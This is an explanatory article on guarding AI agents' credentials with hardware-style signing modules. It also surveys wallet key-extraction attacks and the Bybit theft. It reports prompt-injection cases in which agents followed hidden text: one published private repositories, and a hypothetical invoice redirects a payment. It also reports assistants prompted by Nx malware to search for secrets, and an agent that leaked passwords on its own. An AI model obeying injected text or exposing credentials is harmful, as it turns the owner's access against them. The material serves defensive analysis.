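# Hardware Signers as a Model for Protecting AI Agent Credentials

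## Hardware signers and the proposal to use them for AI agents

A hardware signer is a device that stores a private key, signs data internally and outputs only the signature. A hardware wallet is a hardware signer for cryptocurrency, usually a small device with a screen and one or two buttons. Its owner connects it to an ordinary computer, called the host, which may be infected with malware. Wallet software on the host prepares a payment, and the device signs it. The key stays in the device, so malware on the host has no key to copy.

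In 2026 several companies and researchers proposed separating AI agents from their credentials in the same way. An agent is a program driven by an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as a browser, a command line or a firm's payment system. Many of those actions need credentials, which are now mostly stored where the agent can read them. Under the proposal, a separate signing module, in hardware or software, holds the credential and uses it when the agent requests an action.

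### Keys that sign and tokens that travel

A private key is a very large secret number with a matching public key, which its owner can give to anyone. A signer uses the private key k and a message m to compute a signature, s = Sign(k, m). Anyone with the public key K can check the signature with Verify(K, m, s), which succeeds only if the holder of k signed exactly that message. If one digit of the amount in a signed payment is changed, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to compute k from properly made signatures, so the owner can let strangers see them. A service that uses signatures for login sends a fresh random number each time and accepts only a signature over that number, so a thief who records one login cannot replay it.

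Most credentials that agents use today work differently. An API key, the string of characters that a program sends with its requests to an online service, is a bearer token, which means it works for whoever presents it. *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), an essay from the hardware wallet maker Ledger, gives the payment card number as an everyday example. Waiters and websites see the digits, and anyone who has them can spend the money.

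Unlike a private key, which never has to leave its device, a bearer token has to be sent to the service. A signing module can keep the token away from the agent, but some component must still hold it in readable form at the moment of sending.

However, signing doesn't protect a credential if the key is stored in an ordinary file. For example, developers log in to servers with SSH keys, which are signing credentials, and malware can copy a file containing one as easily as it can copy a password.

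### What agents add to the problem

People have long left passwords in files. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) argues that AI agents make this more dangerous because they inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment and then read text written by strangers, such as bug reports and third-party software documentation. Agents also start other programs, which their own safeguards do not monitor, and act faster than a person can check.

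Text from strangers matters because it can contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content that an agent reads and then follows. The model receives its owner's orders and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a 2025 case that Ganesan lists, a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. (GitHub is the main site where programmers store and share code.) The attacker did not need to see the user's token, because the agent had legitimate access and used it for the attacker, who had none. This makes the agent a "confused deputy," a term that the computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced in 1988.

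A secret that enters the model's context is also hard to remove. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how it spreads from a chat message or configuration file into conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, the code the agent writes and the error messages that code produces. Coding agents also load a project's instruction file at the start of every session, and Radware's *The New .env* describes how these files increasingly contain live keys.

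AI agents sometimes leak credentials without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables, where keys are often stored, and leaked live passwords.

### Thefts and leaks

The best-documented theft began on August 26, 2025, when attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. According to *s1ngularity* (2025), a report by the cloud security company Wiz, a script in the package ran at installation, collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded them to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts.

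The usual figures for the attack, 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, come from GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans public code for secrets. Its analysts listed 1,346 repositories with the attack's naming pattern and found at least one secret in 1,079 of them. The 1,079 figure is therefore a count of repositories, though GitGuardian calls them "developer systems" in its summary and Ganesan calls them machines. The number of machines may be close to that, but some repositories had numbered names, which could mean that one victim sometimes had several.

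About half of the 2,349 secrets still worked when GitGuardian wrote about them. GitHub disabled the repositories after roughly eight hours, but this did not revoke the tokens, and on August 28 an attacker began using them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 5,500 such repositories by the next day and, according to SecurityWeek, more than 6,700 later. GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 82,901 more secrets in the newly public code, 11,168 of them valid.

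The Nx malware also used AI tools. Where it found a command-line assistant such as Claude or Gemini, it prompted the assistant to search the machine for sensitive files. GitGuardian found that this produced the requested list on only 95 of 366 systems, apparently because many assistants refused, though its count covers only the data that the company recovered. Wiz reports success in "hundreds of cases" but does not say out of how many.

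In 2025 and 2026, a self-propagating worm called Shai-Hulud stole the same kinds of token and used them to publish itself inside packages that its victims maintained. Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026*, a vendor's summary of GitGuardian research, reports 294,842 secret occurrences on 6,943 machines for the worm's second wave. Occurrences include repeats, so this count isn't comparable to the 2,349 distinct secrets from Nx. Of the machines, 59% were automated build servers, not developers' laptops. The Hacker News (2026) describes a later attack in which malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, harvested SSH keys, cloud credentials and API tokens from developers' machines.

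Thieves don't need malware to get secrets that are already public. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs a command, and one of the answers is "Yes, and don't ask again". If the user chooses it, the program may save the whole command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that 1,122 of these held at least one secret and that together they held 1,379 different secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mistakenly gives 1,122 as the number of secrets rather than files, and adds 1,160 more secrets from old file versions, shared settings and chat transcripts. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience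 Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports 2,539 secrets, which is the sum of the 1,379 and the 1,160.

Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked. Lakera, another security company, scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the same kind of file in 428 of them. In 30 of those, the file contained live credentials, as bdtechtalks reported in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*.

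Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the file should stay on the developer's machine, that Claude Code tells git to ignore it, and that developers should run secret scanners anyway. These points are reasonable, but they don't solve the problem. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit naming Claude as co-author had changed the file. Two widely used scanners both missed 215 of the exposed secrets, according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026).

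Many more secrets than Apiiro found in Claude Code's settings files have leaked through configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. These files often hold a key for each tool, and popular setup guides often tell users to put keys there. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), GitGuardian reports finding 24,008 unique secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirming 2,117 of them as valid. The total is small beside the 28.65 million new secrets of all kinds that GitGuardian found on public GitHub in 2025. A survey by the company Astrix, which Ganesan cites, gives a better idea of how common it is to rely on fixed keys. It found that 53% of 5,205 open-source MCP servers relied on fixed API keys or access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with limited scope and lifetime.

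### The agent asks and a separate module acts

Ledger summarizes the proposal as "Agents propose. Humans sign. Hardware enforces." *The Missing AI Layer Is Not Security. It's Authority* (2026), by Foundation, another hardware wallet maker, describes a hypothetical treasury department where an agent prepares a payment and a person approves that exact payment on a trusted device. Other versions don't require a person at every step. Kenney and colleagues keep API keys in a software vault that adds the keys to outgoing requests, and in Ganesan's design a person signs limits in advance and confirms only the risky actions.

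A small firm might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. When an invoice for 4,800 euros arrives by email, the agent reads it, finds the matching order and writes a request to pay that amount to a specified account with a specified reference. It passes the request to the signing module, which checks it against the firm's rules, shows it to the bookkeeper, or does both. If the request is approved, the module either signs a payment order with a private key or attaches the bank's API key to the order, and the order goes to the bank. The agent receives a confirmation, and nothing it reads contains the credential.

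Suppose the sender has hidden an instruction to AI agents in the invoice. If the agent held the bank's API key, it could follow the instruction and send the key to the attacker, who could make payments from anywhere until the firm noticed and revoked it. The signing module prevents that theft. But the hidden instruction could instead give a different account number, and the module would then receive a well-formed request from the firm's own agent for a kind of payment the agent makes every day. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that an agent using their own vault can still trigger a harmful action within its permissions, even though it holds no secret. Whether the 4,800 euros go to the wrong account then depends on the firm's rules and on whether the bookkeeper notices the account number.

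### Three attackers

The weakest attacker, such as the sender of the false invoice, controls only text that the agent reads. This attacker has no access to the firm's computers but may still be able to extract secrets that the agent can reach. Microsoft (2026) found that untrusted text on GitHub could lead a version of Claude Code that runs inside automated build jobs to expose those jobs' secrets. With a signing module, such an attacker cannot extract the credential but can still try to influence the agent's requests to the module.

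An attacker who runs code on the host with the user's rights, as the Nx malware did, can do more. Such code can read any file the user can, including a settings file that contains a key. It cannot read a key in separate hardware, but it may be able to submit its own payment request, which the module then has to distinguish from the agent's. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which program asked for a signature. The sender of the false invoice might also gain this level of access, since an agent that can run commands might follow a hidden instruction to install a malicious package.

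The strongest attacker controls the whole operating system. This attacker can read the memory of ordinary programs, including a signing module that runs as one, imitate the agent, and choose what appears on the host's screen. Ganesan's design leaves this attacker out of scope. Hardware wallets have their own screens because they are designed on the assumption that such an attacker may be present. Foundation and Ledger both conclude that important actions should be approved on a separate device rather than on a laptop or phone. Both companies sell such devices, and neither essay reports a test, but the reasoning holds against an attacker this strong, because a prompt on a screen that the attacker controls is no evidence of what the bookkeeper is approving.

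### Five questions to ask of a design

1. Can an attacker copy the secret out? If so, the firm loses control of its account until it revokes the credential, as the Nx victims did.
2. Who can make the module act? It may be the agent alone, or any program on the same machine, or anyone who can get text in front of the agent.
3. Can the module or an approver tell what a request will do? "Pay 4,800 euros to an account this supplier has never used" gives a bookkeeper something to check. A string of encoded data does not.
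4. How much does one approval permit, and for how long? A bookkeeper might approve one invoice, or all payments under 5,000 euros until the end of the year.
5. Does the credential sign, or must the module send it? A signature on one payment order is of no use for another. An API key that leaks on its way to the bank works for any payment the key allows.

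## How a hardware wallet signs and how keys have been extracted

Companies have sold hardware wallets for more than a decade, so there is a long public record of how well the devices prevent key extraction. Understanding that record requires knowing what the device does during a payment and what malware on the host can still do.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the firm in the invoice example pays its supplier 0.08 bitcoin from a hardware wallet.

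1. The device generates the keys. This happens once, at setup. The device draws a large random number, the seed, and computes its private keys from it. It also shows the seed on its own screen as a recovery phrase, usually 12 or 24 ordinary words, which the owner copies onto paper in case the device breaks. Malware on the host sees none of this. It can display a false warning that asks for the phrase, though, and an owner who types the phrase into the computer gives away every key in the wallet.
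2. The host sends an unsigned transaction. Wallet software writes out which coins to spend, the recipient's address, the amount and the fee, and passes this to the device. Malware controls everything at this point and can change the address or the amount.
3. The device decodes the transaction into an address, an amount and a fee. Malware can send a transaction that the device cannot decode. Some devices then offer blind signing, which means approving data that the device cannot show in a form the approver can understand.
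4. The device shows the result on its trusted display, a screen that the signer controls and the host does not. Malware cannot write to this screen, so a changed address appears there for the bookkeeper to notice.
5. The bookkeeper presses a button on the device. Malware on the host cannot press it, but it can keep sending requests and wait for a careless press.
6. The device signs the transaction and returns the signature. Malware can copy the signature, but it fits only this transaction.
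7. The host broadcasts the signed payment. Malware can delay it or hold it back, but it cannot change the payment without invalidating the signature.

The weakest point in this list is the bookkeeper's reading of the screen. *EthClipper* (2021) describes malware that replaces the recipient's address with a lookalike chosen to pass the owner's check on the device. The malware does not alter the wallet itself. Three leading manufacturers confirmed that the attack is potentially dangerous.

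The screen and button also protect the user only if the device signs the transaction it displayed. In August 2026 the wallet maker OneKey reproduced a "transaction replacement attack" on an outdated version of the Ethereum app that runs on Ledger devices, according to Cointelegraph's *OneKey reproduces transaction replacement attack on outdated Ledger Ethereum app* (2026). Ledger had already fixed the flaw in version 1.22.2, and no users lost funds.

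*BeatCoin* (2018) describes a hardware wallet's protection as "logical isolation". The device is plugged into an online computer, and only its design keeps malicious code away from the key. Some owners instead keep an air-gapped wallet on a computer that never goes online. *BeatCoin* showed that malware on that offline computer can still leak the keys through covert channels.

### Why a finished transaction suits this design

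A bitcoin payment specifies the coins, the recipient, the amount and the fee, and once the owner has signed it, the network needs nothing more from the owner. The device can therefore show the whole decision on one small screen, and it needs no network connection of its own. Changing any of these details would invalidate the signature. Nobody can use the payment twice, because a bitcoin transaction specifies the particular coins it spends. An Ethereum transaction includes a sequence number for the same purpose.

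Few other tasks can be approved by signing a single message that states the outcome. An agent that sorts a mailbox makes hundreds of small requests, each depending on the reply to the last, and none of them states the overall result. Many services check a signature only at login and then issue a session token, which is a bearer token, so a signer protects the login but not the requests that follow. Even a cryptocurrency transaction may call a program stored on the blockchain, in which case its effect depends on code outside the transaction.

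### The signing equation

Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets mostly sign with ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, which uses points on a curve that can be added together by a fixed rule. Everyone starts from the same public point, G. The private key is a number, k, and the public key, K, is the point kG, found by adding G to itself k times. A computer can calculate kG almost instantly even when k has nearly 80 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find k from kG.

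To sign, the device picks a fresh random number t, computes the point tG and takes its horizontal coordinate as r. It then computes

s = t⁻¹ (h + r·k) mod n

In this equation, h is a hash of the transaction, a number that works as its fingerprint. The public constant n is the number of different points that repeatedly adding G to itself can produce, and "mod n" means taking the remainder after division by n. Multiplying t⁻¹ by t gives 1 mod n. The signature is the pair (r, s). Textbooks usually write d for the private key and k for the one-time number.

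Everyone can see h, r and s, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, t and k. A toy case with n = 23 shows why this protects the key. The values h = 10, r = 4, k = 7 and t = 5 give s = 3. An outsider learns only that 3t = 10 + 4k (mod 23), and nearly every possible key satisfies this for some t. For example, k = 1 works with t = 20, and k = 8 works with t = 14. With a real n, there are about 10⁷⁷ candidate keys. The value r does depend on t, but using it to find t would mean recovering t from tG, which nobody can do in practice.

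Anyone who learns t can solve for the private key k. With t = 5, the toy equation becomes 15 = 10 + 4k (mod 23), and only k = 7 solves it. Signing two different payments with the same t also exposes k, because it gives two equations with the same two unknowns, and anyone can detect the reuse because r repeats. Many signers therefore use a hash function to compute t from the private key and the message, so a faulty random number generator cannot cause a repeat.

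### A chip that leaked the one-time number

Many signers keep their keys in a secure element. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes this as a small microcontroller that generates secrets, stores them and computes with them, and says that many people consider it inviolable. Roche, of the French laboratory NinjaLab, extracted a private key from one by measuring how long it took to compute the inverse t⁻¹.

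This is a side-channel attack, which uses information that a chip gives off by accident, such as its timing, its power use or the electromagnetic field around it. Roche attacked the YubiKey 5, a small device with an Infineon chip, used for logging in to websites. Infineon's software took slightly different times to invert different values of t, and the differences were visible in the electromagnetic field. The chip first multiplied t by a random 32-bit number to disguise it, but the disguise was too weak. Roche's slides show how to recover t from the disguised number, and then the private key from t.

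The result is a clone of the device. The attacker needs the YubiKey itself, expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill, so NinjaLab advises that logging in with an affected key is still safer than logging in without one. That seems right, since phishing requires none of these things and is far more common. NinjaLab had not checked whether the attack works on other products with Infineon chips, which include some hardware wallets.

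Roche began the disclosure in April 2024, and Infineon had tested a patch by late July, according to SC Media. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) lists the affected devices as the YubiKey 5 with firmware older than 5.7.0 and the YubiHSM 2, a module for servers, with firmware older than 2.4.0. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that newer YubiKeys are not vulnerable. Owners of older ones have to replace them to get the fix, because Yubico does not allow firmware updates on a YubiKey.

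*EthVault* (2025), which proposes a new wallet design, cites earlier work in which researchers recovered private keys from a Trezor One hardware wallet by measuring its power use.

### Lasers and voltage spikes

A fault attack disturbs the chip while it is running. Ledger lists heat, voltage glitches, magnetic fields and lasers among the methods. The disturbance can make the chip skip a security check, such as PIN verification, or produce a faulty signature that reveals information about the key.

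In 2020 Kraken Security Labs extracted keys from the Trezor One and Model T, according to a March 2026 essay by the software researcher Martin Monperrus. The attack required physical access to the device. These models store the key in the memory of a general-purpose microcontroller, which has much less protection against such attacks than a secure element. Owners can reduce the damage by adding a passphrase that the device does not store.

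Trezor's newer Safe models have a secure element. Ledger's *Why Secure Elements make a crucial difference to Hardware Wallet Security* (2025) calls this a huge improvement but finds that a microcontroller still performs critical cryptographic operations, which leaves room for more advanced attacks.

Secure elements have flaws too, and researchers disclosed two in the summer of 2026:

- In June, Ledger and the chipmaker Tropic Square jointly published a vulnerability in TROPIC01, a secure element in the Trezor Safe 7. Trezor replied that even a complete break of this chip alone would not give an attacker the PIN or the funds, because the device has other layers of protection, as Castro (2026), in *Ledger Donjon Discloses Vulnerability in Trezor TROPIC 01 Chip*, reports.
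- In July, Ledger's researchers used a laser to reset the password of a Tangem wallet card, according to The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw* (2026). Tangem called the risk to users "virtually non-existent". Nilov, in *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*, Tangem's reply, points out that the attacker must have the card, prepare the chip invasively and own laser equipment.

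*DeepCover DS28C36*, by Abdellatif and Hériveaux, describes an earlier attack that used lasers to exploit a flaw in a chip that Coinkite's Coldcard Mk4 wallet uses as its second secure element.

The Safe, TROPIC01, Tangem and DeepCover findings all come from the Donjon, the in-house laboratory of Ledger, which sells competing wallets. That is a reason to be careful with the Donjon's judgments of how serious a flaw is, but less of a reason to doubt the flaws themselves. Tropic Square published the TROPIC01 findings jointly with the Donjon, and Tangem mainly disputes the practical risk. Tangem has a good case for most owners, because an attack that needs a laboratory and the owner's card does not scale to thousands of victims. It might still be worthwhile for a card known to control a large sum.

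### Commands that expose a key when combined

An attacker who can run code on the host can extract a key without a laser if the device's own commands can be made to output it. This has happened with keystores, hardware that stores keys for software to use, such as smart cards, USB tokens and the hardware security modules (HSMs) in data centers. Many keystores accept commands in a standard format called PKCS#11.

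Owners need to back up keys or move them between devices, so the standard has a command to "wrap" a key, which means encrypting it under another key and outputting the result. It also has a command to decrypt data. Each command is reasonable on its own, but the standard lets one key do both jobs. *Fixing PKCS#11 by key-diversification*, by Centenaro and Focardi, explains that this is because the standard does not limit the roles a key can take. A program could therefore ask the token to wrap a protected key and then decrypt the result, which would reveal the protected key to the program.

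*Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues, 2010) tested how common this was, using a tool called Tookan. Tookan works out which commands a token supports, builds a model of them, searches the model for a sequence that exposes a key and then tries the sequence on the real token. Of 17 commercial tokens, 9 were vulnerable. The other 8 had "severely restricted functionality", so none offered the full range of functions safely. Secgroup, the research group behind Tookan, also lists tokens that needed no combination of commands and output keys marked as unextractable when a program simply asked to read them, which the standard forbids.

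The usual fix is to restrict roles, so that a key used for wrapping cannot also decrypt data. Bortolozzo and colleagues tested such a secure configuration in a software simulator. Their survey is 16 years old, so it is weak evidence of how many current tokens are vulnerable, but the underlying problem remains for any signer that accepts many kinds of request. A hardware wallet mostly avoids it by having few commands, such as showing an address and signing a transaction.

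Even a correctly configured module may export keys in encrypted form. Yubico's documentation for the YubiHSM describes exporting keys encrypted with a wrapping key, and Monperrus concludes that "non-exportable" in such products often means only that the key cannot leave in readable form.

### Firmware and the dispute over Ledger Recover

Firmware is the software that runs inside the device. It has to use the key to sign, so the owner depends on it not to send the key elsewhere.

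Many Ledger customers learned this in May 2023, when the company announced Ledger Recover, an optional backup service. Knowing Bitcoin describes how the service splits the recovery phrase into three parts and sends them off the device. Wallet makers commonly advertise that keys "never leave the device", but a firmware update had given Ledger devices the ability to send out the recovery phrase, from which anyone can compute the keys.

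Ledger Recover sends nothing from customers who do not sign up, and it was not a theft. Monperrus concludes from it only that the key stays inside the device because of Ledger's firmware policy, not because of anything a customer can verify. The same is true of every signer that accepts updates, because its maker, or anyone who can approve an update in the maker's name, could release firmware that outputs keys.

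A manufacturer can remove this risk by shipping firmware that cannot be updated, as Yubico does with the YubiKey. But then it cannot repair a flaw such as EUCLEAK in devices it has already sold.

### Coldcard: keys that attackers could guess

The most expensive firmware failure of 2026 let thieves work out keys remotely, without extracting them from the devices. Coldcards had been generating seeds with too little randomness since 2021, so the thieves could compute possible seeds on their own computers and check which ones opened wallets with money in them. On July 30, they began emptying bitcoin wallets whose owners had created their keys on Coldcards.

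Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) traces the flaw to a change of software library in March 2021. Coldcard was supposed to generate seeds using only its hardware random number generator. After the change, a software integration mistake caused it to use a general-purpose generator instead, which Coinkite's developer did not know was in the code. According to Bitcoin Optech (2026), that generator's starting values were predictable and specific to the device.

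Coinkite intended 128 bits of randomness, or 2¹²⁸ possible seeds. It estimates that the older Mk2 and Mk3 models provided about 40 bits, or roughly a trillion seeds, few enough for a computer to try. For newer models it estimates 72 bits. The payments company Block, which investigated independently, is more pessimistic about the newer models. Its *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware* attributes at most 32 bits to the secure elements and the rest to timers that an attacker might be able to reconstruct.

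*Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported on August 3, using a figure from Galaxy Research, that thieves had taken about 1,816 bitcoin from more than 5,200 addresses. By November, Galaxy's analysts counted 1,778.84 bitcoin from more than 8,600 addresses, according to *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (CoinLab, 2026).

The code had been public throughout those five years. According to Coinkite, earlier reviews had confirmed that the firmware contained the correct generator, but nobody had checked that seed generation used it. A few weeks before the thefts, the company had also reviewed the code with one of the best available AI models, which missed the flaw. Coinkite assumes the thieves used AI to find it, but offers no evidence.

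New Coldcard firmware generates good seeds, but it cannot repair old ones. Owners have to create a new seed and move their money to it, unless they added at least 50 private dice rolls when they created the old one. A strong, unique passphrase reduces the immediate danger, but Coinkite tells owners who have one to move as well. In November 2022 Ledger's researchers found a similar flaw in seed generation in the browser extension of Trust Wallet, a software wallet.

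### Implants and replaced chips

On October 9, 2026, thieves emptied wallets belonging to people who had bought Ledger devices from CryptoBilis, an authorized reseller in Southeast Asia. Someone had opened the devices before sale and added a small circuit. *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases* (Martin, 2026) reports Ledger's finding that the implant read the recovery phrase from the screen during setup and transmitted it over the mobile phone network. With the phrases, the thieves could rebuild the wallets elsewhere and wait before taking the funds.

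The blockchain analysis company Bitquery estimated that about $102 million was taken from roughly 315 accounts (Zetter, 2026, *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*). Ledger has not confirmed a total.

The secure element in these devices worked as intended. But a wallet has to show the recovery phrase to its owner at least once, and the implant was placed where it could read the phrase too. The tampering was also hard to detect. Mark Karpelès, the former head of the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, bought one of the devices and says it arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's authenticity check because its secure element was genuine. He thinks opening the device is the only reliable way to find the implant (Zorz, 2026, *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft*).

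The extent of the problem is unclear. Ledger said all the confirmed thefts involved devices from CryptoBilis and that it was reviewing reports from elsewhere. A German buyer told Zetter he had found implants in two Ledgers bought at branches of MediaMarkt, a large electronics chain, though he had lost no money. The hardware researcher Joe Grand had found implants in Ledgers from unauthorized sellers months earlier and told the company in March.

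Grand also found two altered Trezors, according to *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants* (Zetter, 2026). Someone had replaced the microcontroller in each with a chip that gave each new owner one of about a dozen recovery phrases chosen in advance. Grand told Trezor about one of them on August 10, but on October 13 a Trezor executive wrote that there was "not a single piece of evidence" of compromised Trezor devices. By November 2 the company was warning that some of its wallets might contain an implant, according to *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant* (Markovic, 2026).

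A firmware update cannot fix an altered device. Ledger told CryptoBilis customers to move their money to a new device with a new recovery phrase, and told resellers never to sell returned products.

### What a security certificate covers

Most secure elements are certified under Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme. The maker writes a security target, which states what the product protects and against what kind of attacker, and a licensed laboratory tests those claims. The grade, from EAL1 to EAL7, measures how thorough the evaluation was. A separate rating called AVA_VAN, which goes up to level 5, measures how capable an attacker the product resisted.

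The certificate covers only the product described in the security target, and that product may be one of several chips in a device. The *Ledger Stax Security Target* (2025), published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, gives the EAL6+ grade for the wallet's main chip, made by STMicroelectronics, and lists the separate microcontroller and wireless chip as supporting hardware. Tangem's cards also use an EAL6+ chip, but Ledger used a laser to exploit a flaw in the firmware that Tangem runs on it.

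Evaluators can also miss flaws in the part they do examine. A reader's comment on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog (2024) quotes the EUCLEAK paper's estimate that the vulnerable Infineon chips and software passed about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, all at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5. The reader concluded that this undermines trust in the evaluation process as well as in Infineon. That is fair, but certification may still have made attacks harder, since Roche needed costly equipment and considerable skill.

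Certificates help even less against the failures that cost the most in 2026. A test of how well a chip resists tampering does not cover a circuit someone later hides behind the screen or a wallet maker's mistake in generating seeds. Trezor, another competitor, argued after the Coldcard thefts that security cannot rely on certifications.

### Whether anyone can check that a key has not left

A valid signature proves that someone has the private key, but it does not show where the key is or how many copies exist. Monperrus credits this point to an earlier paper by Thomas Hardjono and uses it to argue that users have to trust the claim that "keys never leave the device". In his example, an exchange locks its signing device in a vault, but its customers cannot tell whether a copy of the key is also on a server, in which case the vault does not protect them.

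Monperrus thinks three things would make the claim verifiable. The device must generate the key itself, because a key from outside may already have been copied. A third party must be able to verify, without access to the device, that the key cannot leave it. And the code that handles the key must be open to inspection, because proof that a secret program is running does not show whether it exports keys.

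Monperrus finds that no consumer wallet meets this standard. Ledger devices generate keys in a secure element, but part of their firmware is secret and they give outsiders no proof. The Trezor One and Model T have open firmware, but they also give no proof, and a thief with physical access can extract the key. He does not assess Trezor's newer models with secure elements.

He wants wallets to support remote attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about where a key is kept or which code is running. Partial versions already exist outside the consumer market. A YubiHSM can issue a certificate that it generated a particular key internally, and Google's cloud HSM service offers similar evidence customers can check. When a service offers none, companies sometimes pay an independent auditor to watch the key being generated. Some key management companies run open code in an enclave, a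 protected area of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine is not supposed to read, and publish attestations of that code. However, researchers have broken several kinds of enclave.

Monperrus acknowledges that attestation still requires trust in the manufacturer. The chip's maker installs the key that signs the evidence, and a leak of that key or tampering at the factory would make the evidence worthless. Attestation would still be better than an advertising claim. At present, users depend on outside researchers, who do not always feel free to publish. Rashid (2018) found a flaw and gave up Ledger's bounty for it because the terms would have prevented him from publishing his report.

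Attestation would not have prevented the large thefts of 2026. Coldcards generated keys internally with public code, and an attestation could have correctly confirmed that the faulty code was running. The altered Ledgers had genuine secure elements, which could have produced valid attestations while an implant read the screen.

The recovery phrase is another obstacle because it is a complete copy of the keys, and nearly every wallet asks its owner to write it down outside the device. A wallet could prove that no copy existed only if it had no recovery phrase, but then its owner would lose the money if the device broke.

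## The Bybit theft: hardware wallets approved a hidden change

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, including 401,347 ether, from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, whose keys stay off online computers. Three of six authorized people had to sign each payment using hardware wallets. The thieves altered the website where the signers reviewed payments, and the signers' devices then signed a message that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

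### An altered website

Bybit managed the wallet through Safe{Wallet}, a website for shared wallets. One signer proposes a payment, the site shows it to the others, and each approves it in a browser and then on a hardware wallet.

The attackers, whom Safe identified as the North Korean group Lazarus, first targeted one of Safe's developers. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), on February 4 the developer downloaded a program presented as a stock investment simulator, which the attackers used to break into the developer's Mac. They then hijacked session tokens for Safe's Amazon cloud account to bypass multi-factor authentication.

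On February 19, at 15:29 UTC, someone replaced a JavaScript file that Safe's website sends to visitors' browsers, according to forensic findings quoted in a Daily Hodl article (Richardson, 2025). The malicious code disappeared from the server two minutes after the theft, according to *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025). The security firm Sygnia still found copies in the signers' browser caches. It found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

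*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains what the code did. For other customers, the site worked normally. When a Bybit signer approved a payment from the cold wallet, the code set the real transaction aside and sent a different one to be signed. It then put the real transaction back on the page with the new signature attached, so the next signer also saw the expected payment. The signature did not match the transaction stored beside it, but Safe's server apparently did not check for this at the time, as it does now.

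A week after the theft, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) announced that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or in the website's source code. That fits the other findings, because the attackers had changed only the copy on the server, which a review of the published source would not have revealed.

### What the signers could see

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. According to CertiK's summary of his account, the team was making a routine transfer, and all the signers saw the correct address and transaction data at Safe's genuine URL. He did not check the data on his Ledger device before signing.

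It is unclear how much he would have learned from it. Safe wallets sign messages in a format called EIP-712. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) explains that Ethereum's developers introduced the format to replace raw data with labeled fields. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a hardware wallet would likely have displayed. A wallet without EIP-712 support would have offered only blind signing. One with support, such as the Trezor Model T they tested, would have shown a destination address, an amount of ether, a long string of encoded data and a field called "operation".

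Unlike the real message, the altered one had an unfamiliar destination, an amount of zero, and a 1 instead of a 0 in the "operation" field. A signer who compared every field with the intended payment could have caught the change. But Bybit had approved a legitimate token transfer with a 1 in that field five weeks earlier, and nothing on the screen would have shown what this request would do.

### What the message did to the wallet

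Bybit's wallet was a pair of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. One held the money and a pointer to the other, which contained the rules for spending it. Under those rules, three valid signatures could authorize either an ordinary call to another contract (operation 0) or a "delegatecall" (operation 1). A delegatecall runs another contract's code as if it were part of the wallet, which lets that code change the wallet's stored data.

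1. The attackers collected the three signatures and submitted the message themselves, which Safe's rules allow anyone to do.
2. The wallet checked the signatures and found them valid.
3. Because the operation was 1, the wallet ran code from a contract that the attackers had written.
4. This code had a function called "transfer", which took an address and an amount, exactly like the standard function for sending tokens. It sent nothing. It wrote the address over the wallet's pointer to its rules.
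5. The wallet now followed rules that the attackers had written, and they emptied it. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) found that this took 13 blocks, or between two and three minutes.

The thieves did not need the signers' private keys. The three signatures came from the signers' own devices, and after step 4 the wallet no longer required Bybit's signatures. If the thieves had held three keys, they could have signed a payment to themselves and would have had no reason to alter a website.

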